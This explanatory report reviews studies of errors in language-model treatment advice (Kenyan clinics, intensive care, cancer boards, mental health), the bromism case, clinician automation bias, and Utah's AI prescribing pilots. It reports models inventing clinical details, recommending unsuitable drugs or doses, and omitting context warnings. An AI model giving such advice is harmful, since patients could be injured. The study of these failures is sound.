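These scores measure models against a clinician's checklist, so they don't show whether doctors would finish more of the cases. The pass mark also treats all omissions alike. A model that skipped a routine record lookup would fail, just as one that never checked our patient's kidney function before she started apixaban would.

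## What errors have clinical reviewers found in model-proposed therapies?

KlinikeBench's checklist can show that a model skipped a step, but judging how much the omission matters to the patient takes clinical training. Several research teams have therefore asked clinicians to record the errors in models' treatment advice. The most useful of these reviews covers advice that clinicians in Kenya received while seeing patients.

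### 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe on their own. In early 2024 the company added a button to its electronic medical record that sends the visit notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and displays its advice. The clinician can follow the advice or ignore it. GPT-4o had no special training for Kenya and did not receive the country's clinical guidelines.

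*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that clinicians used in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits in which the clinician had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. They read the original notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

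The reviewers found potentially harmful advice from the model in 115 visits (7.8%), and rated the concern as major in 37 and minor in 78. They also had safety concerns about the clinicians' original notes in 547 visits (37%), half of them because of an unsuitable drug. These percentages don't show that the model was safer than the clinicians, because it worked from their notes and the reviewers answered different questions about the notes and the model's advice.

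The patients were mostly young. Only 14 were 60 or older, so the review is a poor guide to patients like our 78-year-old woman.

### Seven types of error

Three other reviews cover sicker patients. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), seven critical-care pharmacists checked drug plans that four models from 2023 had written for invented intensive-care patients. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 256 poisoned patients in China to compare GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with senior physicians at writing the first ward-round record, which includes a treatment plan. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with a Turkish tumor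 board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment together.

Between them, the reviews contain seven types of error:

| Type of error | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable drug | An inappropriate antibiotic, which the clinician then prescribed | 54 of 1,469 Kenyan visits |
| Wrong dose | 250 mL of a concentrated salt solution instead of 30 mL | 6 of 1,469 Kenyan visits |
| Missing action | No pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen | 37 of 1,469 Kenyan visits, counting only missed diagnoses |
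| Misread record | "FGC", for "fair general condition", read as "female genital circumcision" | 22 of 1,469 Kenyan visits |
| Invented detail | "No signs of dehydration", when the notes did not mention hydration | 8 of 1,469 Kenyan visits |
| Advice unsuited to local conditions | A test that the clinic could not do | 7 of 1,469 Kenyan visits |
| Wrong order or intensity | Chemotherapy for a cancer patient whom the board chose to monitor | 8 of 84 such patients with Gemini 2.5, 49 of 84 with MedGemma |

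In the intensive-care cases, the unsuitable drugs were often ones the patient was already taking, because the models tended to continue existing medications. For example, they continued baclofen, a muscle relaxant, for someone with no muscle spasms. A model that does this would leave ibuprofen on our patient's medication list.

Wrong doses were rare in Kenya, but a single one can kill. The salt solution in the table was a reasonable choice for a patient with dangerous pressure inside the skull. Only the dose was wrong, and Chase and colleagues judged that it would probably have caused serious injury or death.

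Omissions are the most common error when reviewers check a plan against a list of what it should contain. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), eight models omitted 19.3% of the treatment decisions that the rubrics called for and made errors in 3.2%. Zhu and colleagues found about 1.5 omissions per record from the two models, compared with 0.7 from physicians. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The Kenyan study's figure for omissions is probably too low, because the reviewers' main safety question was about harmful recommendations.

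Agweyu and colleagues counted both misread records and invented details as hallucinations, which they found in 50 visits (3.4%). In 20 of these, the reviewers did not explain the problem well enough to classify it. Most of the rest were misreadings of information in the notes. For example, the model flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. That error could equally count as advice unsuited to local conditions, so the error types overlap.

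Physicians also invent details. In Zhu and colleagues' study, physicians' records contained 0.28 fabrications on average, about the same as GPT-5.1's 0.24 and DeepSeek's 0.26. One physician recorded blood-pressure drugs as given when the patient had never received them.

Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan clinics because it called for unavailable tests or drugs. The model failed to adapt in seven of the 316 visits where the notes described a constraint, or about 2%. The other 1,153 visits don't show whether it would adapt, because their notes described no constraint. In the study by Normand and colleagues, a different model had more trouble with British practice.

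### Harmful advice that fits the guidelines

The Kenyan reviewers also judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses (99%) were consistent with local guidelines. Since only 14 were not, at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses must have been consistent with them.

Both figures can be true. The 99% combines "yes" with "mostly", so a page of sound advice could pass despite one unsuitable drug. Guidelines also depend on a correct diagnosis. If the clinician has mistaken pneumonia for a cold and the model doesn't correct the error, advice to rest and drink fluids still fits the guideline for colds. Finally, a plan can be dangerous because of what it leaves out, even if everything it recommends follows the guidelines.

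Agweyu and colleagues later audited the 37 major cases, and the results support this last explanation. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. Many were also judgment calls, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37. The number of clear and serious errors may therefore be well below 37.

The same gap between following guidelines and satisfying physicians appeared in the intensive-care study by Lu and colleagues.

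### What the clinicians did with the advice

In 917 of the visits (62%), the clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. They made minor changes in 358 visits and major ones in 194. For a two-year-old with a cold, for instance, the clinician corrected the dose of an allergy medicine to suit the child's age. In 118 visits, the changes fully or partly removed a risk that had been in the original notes.

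But clinicians also carried 67 of the 115 harmful suggestions (58%) into their final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part. They followed helpful warnings much less often, acting on about a quarter (118 of 480) and keeping to a risky plan in the other 362 visits. Agweyu and colleagues give this rate as 22%, apparently because they divide by all visits with an existing risk, including those where the model did not help.

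The audit suggests that clinicians may have adopted harmful advice and ignored so much of the good advice because they were busy and rarely edited the notes. When a model endorses a mistake already in the notes, a clinician who does nothing counts as adopting the advice, whereas following a helpful warning requires changing the plan. Automation bias could also explain the adoption of harmful advice, but not why clinicians ignored so much of the good advice. Clinicians at the same clinics also told interviewers that they lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions did not fit local practice.

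Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the harmful cases and found no patient injured by the advice. However, a patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not appear in those records.

### Three hundred patients with colorectal cancer

Cancer treatment illustrates errors in order or intensity more clearly, because patients often need several treatments in sequence. Farzaliyeva and colleagues gave the information that the tumor board had seen for each of 300 patients to Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, and MedGemma, a smaller Google model trained on medical data. Only Gemini also received the US National Cancer Institute's treatment guidelines. Two senior board members rated the recommendations without knowing which model had written them, and settled disagreements by discussion.

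| Rating | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | MedGemma without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fully concordant with the board | 245 | 171 |
| Partially concordant | 23 | 64 |
| Discordant | 32 | 65 |
| Safe | 251 | 187 |
| Potentially risky | 42 | 76 |
| Harmful | 7 | 37 |

Partially concordant recommendations were clinically acceptable but differed from the board's decision in the order, intensity or scope of treatment. Gemini made 268 fully or partially concordant recommendations, but raters judged only 251 of its recommendations safe, so at least 17 were concordant to some degree but not judged safe. For MedGemma, the number was at least 48.

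MedGemma mostly erred by treating too much. For 49 of the 84 patients whom the board chose to monitor, it recommended chemotherapy to accompany surgery. Gemini did this for only eight, but it also recommended monitoring for eight of the 126 patients for whom the board chose that chemotherapy. Both models did badly when the board chose surgery or a similar procedure. Gemini recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer rather than cure it, for six of those nine patients. Nine patients are too few for a reliable rate, but a patient with an operable cancer might lose the chance of a cure because of that error.

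Only Gemini had the guidelines, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the model itself. The raters also belonged to the board whose decisions served as the answer key, which may have made them more likely to judge a different plan wrong.

Until recently, models made cruder mistakes. In an early study, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (2023), Chen, Kann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how to treat breast, prostate and lung cancer, using 26 descriptions of the disease and four wordings of the question for each. All 102 answers that recommended treatment included at least one treatment from the American guideline, but 35 of them also included at least one that the guideline did not recommend for that patient's disease. The researchers warn that even experts find it hard to spot a wrong recommendation among correct ones.

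Thirteen of the 104 answers contained a treatment that was not part of any recommended regimen, such as local treatment for a cancer that had already spread. The number of these answers varied with the wording of the question. Six came from asking "What is the treatment for" the disease, and only one came from the version that mentioned the guideline.

### Mental health, where experts disagree about the answer

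A model's cancer recommendation can be compared with a tumor board's decision, but mental health experts disagree so often that *Curbside Chatbots*, the November 2026 audit, has no answer key. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, to 19 written cases. Each case had three versions, written as if from a clinician, a family member or the patient. For each case, 29 of the models also rated long lists of treatments as a first choice, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent), so a low rating reflects the models' judgment rather than a clinician's.

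When asked an open question about what to do, the models rarely recommended options they rated poorly. Only eight of the 239 options that appeared in at least 5% of these answers had an average rating below zero. When the models were asked about one type of treatment, such as medication or procedures, the figure rose to 136 of 777. For example, when asked about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they mentioned deep brain stimulation, a type of brain surgery, in 95% of answers, although they rated it −1.8 as a first choice.

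Most of these were not really errors. Of the 408 answers that mentioned deep brain stimulation, 382 reserved it for illness that had resisted other treatment. Models rated benzodiazepines, a class of addictive sedatives, below zero for anxiety, and nearly every answer that mentioned one included a warning or a time limit. If a reader misses the condition attached to a treatment, it can look as though the model recommended it too early. Counting only treatment names would have recorded hundreds of errors that the full answers did not contain.

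The models also gave clinicians and patients different advice about the same case. For binge-eating disorder, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition, in 92% of answers to clinicians' open questions but only 18% of answers to patients'. This looks like an omission, since the models rated the drug highly for patients too, but leaving it out may sometimes be wise. The clinicians' versions of the cases always named the diagnosis, while the patients' versions often gave only symptoms. People with bulimia or anorexia may describe their eating in similar terms, and the drug is risky for them.

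Two cases tested whether models would avoid recommending treatment when none was needed. The models recommended an average of five interventions for a person with no sign of illness who was grieving three weeks after a spouse's death, and more than half the answers suggested supportive therapy. They recommended fewer than two for someone with ordinary stress. The average across all the cases was nearly 12, so the models did recommend fewer interventions in these two.

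### The man who replaced his salt

An answer can also be harmful because the model has no information about the question's purpose. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily.

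A man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health. He could find advice only on cutting down sodium, so he decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, and too much causes psychosis, rashes and unsteadiness. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, and the normal maximum is 7.3. He recovered after three weeks in the hospital.

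The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows exactly what answer he got from ChatGPT. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors suspect the text was about some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

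That answer can be correct in chemistry or cleaning, and it became dangerous only when the man applied it to food. A reviewer who checked its factual accuracy might therefore have found nothing wrong. The model failed to ask what the answer was for, which the doctors presume a medical professional would have done, so the error is an omission in the classification above.

A single case can't show how often this happens, and the model was old. For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth put the man's question to four current chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but he found that they now leave out important information. His test was informal, but its results fit the pattern in the larger reviews.

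### How far do reviewers agree?

All these error counts depend on the reviewers. In the intensive-care study, seven pharmacists reviewed each of GPT-3.5's seven plans, and every plan contained a life-threatening error according to at least one of them. But only 19 of the 49 reviews reported such an error, an average of fewer than three pharmacists per plan. The rate of dangerous plans is 100% if one pharmacist's judgment is enough, and lower if a majority must agree.

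Reviewers' agreement also varies with the subject. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model answers about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. One was consistently harsher than another, so adding more raters would not necessarily produce a shared standard.

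At the other extreme, *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports values between 0.75 and 0.94 for five experts. Those figures describe the reliability of the five experts' average score, which is higher than that of one expert's score. If R is the reliability of the average of k raters, the reliability of a single rater is

R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

The 0.90 for medical advice is based on five raters and falls to 0.65 for one expert. The lowest value, 0.75 for instructions on how to take the medicine, falls to 0.37. The single-expert values matter for Kenya, where one physician reviewed most of the visits. All 30 reviewers had passed a test on practice cases, but they could pass with up to half their answers one step away from the agreed rating. A second physician independently checked a random tenth of the visits.

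Raw percentages can overstate how well reviewers agree, because some agreement happens by chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who marked clinical answers agreed 84% of the time, but their average kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61.

Reviewers may also agree about a model's treatment plan but not about its reasoning. Farzaliyeva and colleagues cite a pilot study of 15 patients in which reviewers agreed moderately on whether ChatGPT's plans matched a tumor board's, with kappas of 0.33 to 0.58. They agreed barely more than chance on whether its justifications were sound, with kappas of 0.05 to 0.09.

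### Why error rates from different studies don't line up

Reviewers found hallucinations in 12.5% of GPT-3.5's cancer answers and 3.4% of GPT-4o's responses in Kenya, but these rates can't be compared directly because the studies defined hallucination differently. In the cancer study, Chen and colleagues counted treatments outside any recommended regimen, while the Kenyan reviewers counted fabricated or inaccurate information of any kind. Zhu and colleagues counted only content that the patient's record did not support. They classed one order for too low a level of nursing care as a fabrication, though it could equally count as the wrong intensity of treatment.

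Studies also use different denominators for their error rates. Suppose a model writes 100 plans with ten recommendations each, and 20 of the plans each contain one harmful recommendation. The error rate is 20% per plan but 2% per recommendation. The Kenyan figures are per visit, Chase and colleagues' figures are per review, and the 19.3% omission rate in cancer care is the percentage of rubric items omitted.

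Results also depend on how each study settles disagreements between reviewers. In Kenya, one reviewer's opinion was usually enough. Chen and colleagues used the majority opinion of three oncologists, the Turkish raters discussed cases until they agreed, and in NOHARM an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it that way. The same plans would look most dangerous under a rule that counts any single reviewer's concern and safest under NOHARM's rule.

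Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that some harm scales, including the World Health Organization's, grade what happened to the patient, while others grade what could have happened. Of the Kenyan responses, 7.8% could have caused harm, but none did as far as the clinics could tell.

Even results from the same tool may not be comparable. In a later trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a panel rated 4.2% of 1,000 outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but all 1,000 came with a red alert, so they were not a sample of the tool's ordinary advice.

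Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the same reviewers apply the same rules to the same patients, but they still need checking. Zhu and colleagues rated eight of DeepSeek's records, five of GPT-5.1's and two of the physicians' as having potential for permanent harm or worse, out of 256 each. They report the difference as statistically significant, but a chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in omissions is much stronger, since both models left out more than twice as much as the physicians did.

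## Does clinician review catch the errors, and where do the rules require it?

Hospitals and software companies mostly count on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes before they reach the patient. This check fails if the clinician accepts bad advice or ignores good advice. Suppose a model recommends starting our 78-year-old patient on half the usual dose of apixaban and stopping her ibuprofen. The ibuprofen advice is right, but the apixaban dose is wrong because she meets only one of the label's three conditions for reducing it. If her doctor accepts the whole plan, she will be less protected against a stroke, and if her doctor dismisses it all, she will stay on a painkiller that could make her bleed.

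Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, argue for selective reliance. They want studies to measure the harmful changes a model causes, the corrections that clinicians miss, and the work of checking its advice.

In the Kenyan safety review, clinicians kept 58% of the harmful suggestions and acted on only about a quarter of the helpful warnings.

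### Why clinicians accept bad advice

Clinicians can fall into automation bias without being careless. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one plan out of 50, and a doctor reviews 20 plans a day. She will get a plan with a serious error about every two and a half days, and because the plans in between are sound, she will come to think that checking is a waste of time.

This is why Wu and colleagues worry about models that are usually right. But a better model would leave patients worse off only if the decline in doctors' vigilance outweighed the drop in the model's errors. If a model is wrong in one of every 50 plans and the doctor catches half the errors, one plan in 100 reaches a patient with an error. If a better model is wrong in one of every 500 plans and the doctor catches none of the errors, the figure is one in 500. Patients could still be worse off if a hospital responded to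 the better model by removing its other checks.

Most experiments on automation bias concern diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews several. In mammography, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, erroneous advice from a model misled even physicians trained in how AI works, so such training may not be enough protection. Sánchez treats these results as preliminary because they come from single studies or from designs that can't rule out other explanations.

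Reviewers may also lose the skills they need for checking. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real and extends to prescribing, a doctor who always lets software calculate the apixaban dose may eventually be less able to notice a wrong one.

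Doctors could save time by checking only the advice that a model rates as uncertain, but these ratings are unreliable. Barone and colleagues cite an evaluation of four model families in which the models' confidence ratings tended to be too high. Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers worked better in some analyses, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

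Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. Sánchez suggests that clinicians form their own view before they consult the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and look into any disagreement. A doctor who has already written "stop ibuprofen" will notice if the model's plan leaves it out. The suggestion is sensible, but it is part of a conceptual framework that nobody has tested.

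### 101 physicians and the advice they left out

The best evidence on clinicians neglecting good advice comes from a randomized study in the revised version of the NOHARM paper. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist physicians write management plans for six cases each. For two cases, the physicians could use internet searches and medical references but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, then the strongest model on the benchmark when prompted for a complete, concise plan. For the remaining two, they could use anything, including commercial clinical AI tools.

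Every physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians could not explain the result. The researchers also varied the order of the conditions. The study produced 606 plans, 202 in each condition, and the researchers scored them with the same rubrics and severity-weighted F1 they used for the models.

The participants were experienced doctors. About half worked at academic medical centers, and most of the others worked in community hospitals or private practice. Forty-seven said they already used AI often or daily. The researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the participants may have been more interested in AI than the average doctor.

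Physicians scored higher in both conditions with AI than in the one without it. Wu and colleagues describe the gains as statistically significant but modest, and the assisted physicians scored below many AI systems working alone. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 did at least as well as GPT-4 alone.

One reason is that many physicians made little or no use of the AI. Only 72 of the 101 physicians with access to GPT-5.4 sent it any messages. Those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with better plans. When the researchers regrouped the plans by whether the physician had used AI, the gap between users and non-users was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions. This comparison is weaker because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or had different cases.

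Across 222 case conversations, physicians' plans also often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. The physicians thought of other appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

That combined score is an upper limit that a careful doctor might not want to reach, because it requires accepting every suggestion without judgment, which is automation bias. NOHARM's scoring also barely penalizes unnecessary additions. As with the models' plans, some of the omissions may be routine follow-up that the physicians took for granted. This affects the comparison between conditions less, since the same grader scored all three.

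The study could not directly measure how often physicians would catch bad advice, because the researchers did not plant errors in GPT-5.4's answers. It also does not show that patients would do better without a doctor. The physicians worked from written cases, whereas our patient's own doctor can ask how much she fears a bleed and whether she still buys ibuprofen.

### Penda's attempt to make warnings harder to ignore

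In the Kenyan safety review, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda Health later changed the design. Its AI Consult tool, also built on GPT-4o, checks the notes in the background during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician can ignore a yellow one but has to open a red one before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms.

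The tool did not achieve this by itself. At first, clinicians left a red warning unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of visits. After Penda had colleagues coach them and tracked how they responded, that share fell to about 20%. This suggests that clinicians can learn to act on good advice if their employer puts effort into it.

The benefit to patients is less certain. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so a study needs a very large number of patients to detect an effect on recovery. The physicians rated the clinicians' notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve them more than it improves care. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together.

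### Do the two sets of errors cancel out?

The combined plans in the NOHARM study suggest that doctors and models can make up for each other's omissions. But *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a late-2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that argues clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add up instead of canceling out.

How much clinician review helps depends on whether the doctor and the model miss the same problems. Suppose each misses 20% of the problems in a set of cases. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the problems escape both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, 20% still do.

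The physicians and GPT-5.4 had the same complete written cases, so each had a fair chance of catching what the other missed. In practice, the model often depends on what the doctor types. If our patient's doctor wrongly believes she has stopped taking ibuprofen, he won't mention it. The model then recommends apixaban without a warning, and he may take the lack of a warning as confirmation that there is no interaction.

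This kind of error is more likely to be found if the model works from the patient's record or questions her directly. Seugling's newsletter also advises doctors to check the dose and open the cited source, but these checks would not help here, because the dose and the source could both be correct.

### Doctronic's refills in Utah

In most places, a licensed professional must authorize a prescription, even if software suggested it. Utah is testing an exception to this rule. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive specific state rules for a company while monitoring the results. The office gave its first prescribing waiver to Doctronic, a telehealth company, whose service launched in January 2026.

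Doctronic's system can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of nearly 200 common drugs for conditions such as asthma and high blood pressure. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the fee as $4.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a chatbot handles a refill. The patient confirms his identity on a website, and the chatbot asks about his medicines and medical history. It then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers him to a Doctronic doctor. The state also requires the system to ask about new side effects, allergies and whether the drug is still working, and to check for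 interactions. Patients and pharmacists can request a human review at any time.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the waiver leaves federal law in force, and injured patients can still sue the company. But the state licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorized, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, a doctor's name on a prescription may therefore not mean the doctor reviewed the request beforehand.

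Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Deseret News (2026) reported the 99% figure at the launch. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases, so either many of the different diagnoses called for the same treatment or the study defined a matching plan loosely. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test refills.

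About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the reviewing clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk to the patient from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system could exploit, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

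A clinician was still authorizing every request at that time, so the clean record applies to the AI and a human reviewer together and can't show how safe the AI would be alone.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that the system would renew prescriptions without the necessary clinical oversight. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned about the program from the news.

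Officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said that practicing specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. They also pointed out that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The physician review was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that month, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later stages, when that review ends.

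Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says that Utah has in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing in principle, but want stricter standards, as rigorous as those for doctors. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, expects that handing over routine tasks to AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients. A state senator who sponsored the law describes its principle as "doctor, not device", with automation supporting human judgment, though this fits the first stage of the pilot better than the last.

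### Legion, Nolla and August AI

Utah has since approved further pilots. In one, Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines that patients already take, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety. It can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because it includes a patient's first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that adults in Utah can get acne treatments applied to the skin without an office visit, but not pills or treatment for severe acne. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can only choose from treatment plans approved in advance. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*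 (2026) reports that the pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

In all three pilots, doctors review less as the system builds up a record:

| Pilot | What the AI can prescribe | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | First 250 renewals in each drug class | Renewals in the second phase, soon after issue | Random sample of about 10% |
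| Legion | Renewals of certain psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, checked daily | Weekly check of a sample |

August AI, a health companion app, also has approval to authorize routine refills, but had not begun as of early October.

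Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. This is below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion in its first stage, but agreement should be lower when clinicians have to choose a treatment. Two dermatologists may reasonably pick different creams for the same patient, whereas a prescription renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision.

Acne creams are also among the safer prescriptions, but some have contraindications. Tazarotene, for example, is unsuitable in pregnancy, which a photograph of the face can't reveal. In the first stage, a doctor could stop such a prescription before it reached the patient. In the second, the patient might have used the cream for a day before a doctor reviewed her case, and in the third, a doctor might never review it. Review after the fact is useful for finding patterns of error and correcting the system,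 but it can't protect the first patient affected.

### What the agreement rates can establish

Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

How demanding these thresholds are depends on how many requests ought to be refused. If doctors would refuse only one request in 200, a system that approved everything would agree with them 99.5% of the time and would probably pass both stages. It would be more informative to measure how often the system refuses, or passes to a human, the requests that doctors would refuse. Doctronic's monthly reports must at least give approvals and denials separately, so they would show if the system never refused a request.

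Small samples can also miss rare errors. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that none will occur in the first 250. Even over Legion's 1,250 reviewed requests, the chance of seeing none is 29%. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would make about 100 such mistakes.

Automation bias can inflate the agreement rate. A doctor who sees that the AI has approved a refill may approve it too, and if the doctor misses an error by the AI, the case still counts as agreement. Utah could reduce this problem by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. The agreement rate would then be a better guide to whether review can be safely relaxed.

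### Medicare, the FDA and the European Union

Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, keeps the clinician in charge of its annual wellness visits. Seugling reports that Medicare's guidance of November 25, 2026 lets AI collect a patient's history, reconcile her medication list, screen her for depression and draft a prevention plan, but requires the clinician to review each of these. If our patient's list still omits the ibuprofen after the AI has reconciled it, the clinician is responsible for catching the omission.

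Whether the software itself needs approval is a separate question. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
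- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is met if a clinician can check the advice, even if she never does. The exemption therefore relies on clinician review, which the Kenyan and NOHARM studies found unreliable. The reasons a language model gives her for its advice may also be incomplete, as they were in the advertising experiment by Omar and colleagues.

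The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 edition, it treated software that gave a single specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as outside the exemption. In the January 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

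This fits some treatment decisions better than others. "Stop the ibuprofen tablets" may well be the only appropriate advice for our patient while she is on an anticoagulant. But whether she should start the anticoagulant depends on how she weighs the risk of a bleed against the risk of a stroke, so more than one answer is appropriate. Software that only told her doctor to start apixaban could fall outside the lenient policy, but it could still qualify for the exemption if it instead set out both options and the reasons for each.

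The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a system that deals directly with patients can't use it. This leaves the Utah pilots' status under federal rules uncertain. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the Nolla acne system is a medical device that needed FDA review before its pilot began.

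The European Union has no comparable exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check. Its Medical Device Regulation classifies software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it to be used in decisions about an individual's diagnosis or treatment. Such software generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do, up to class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A tool that recommends anticoagulants could therefore face a demanding assessment in Europe even if it qualified for the American exemption.

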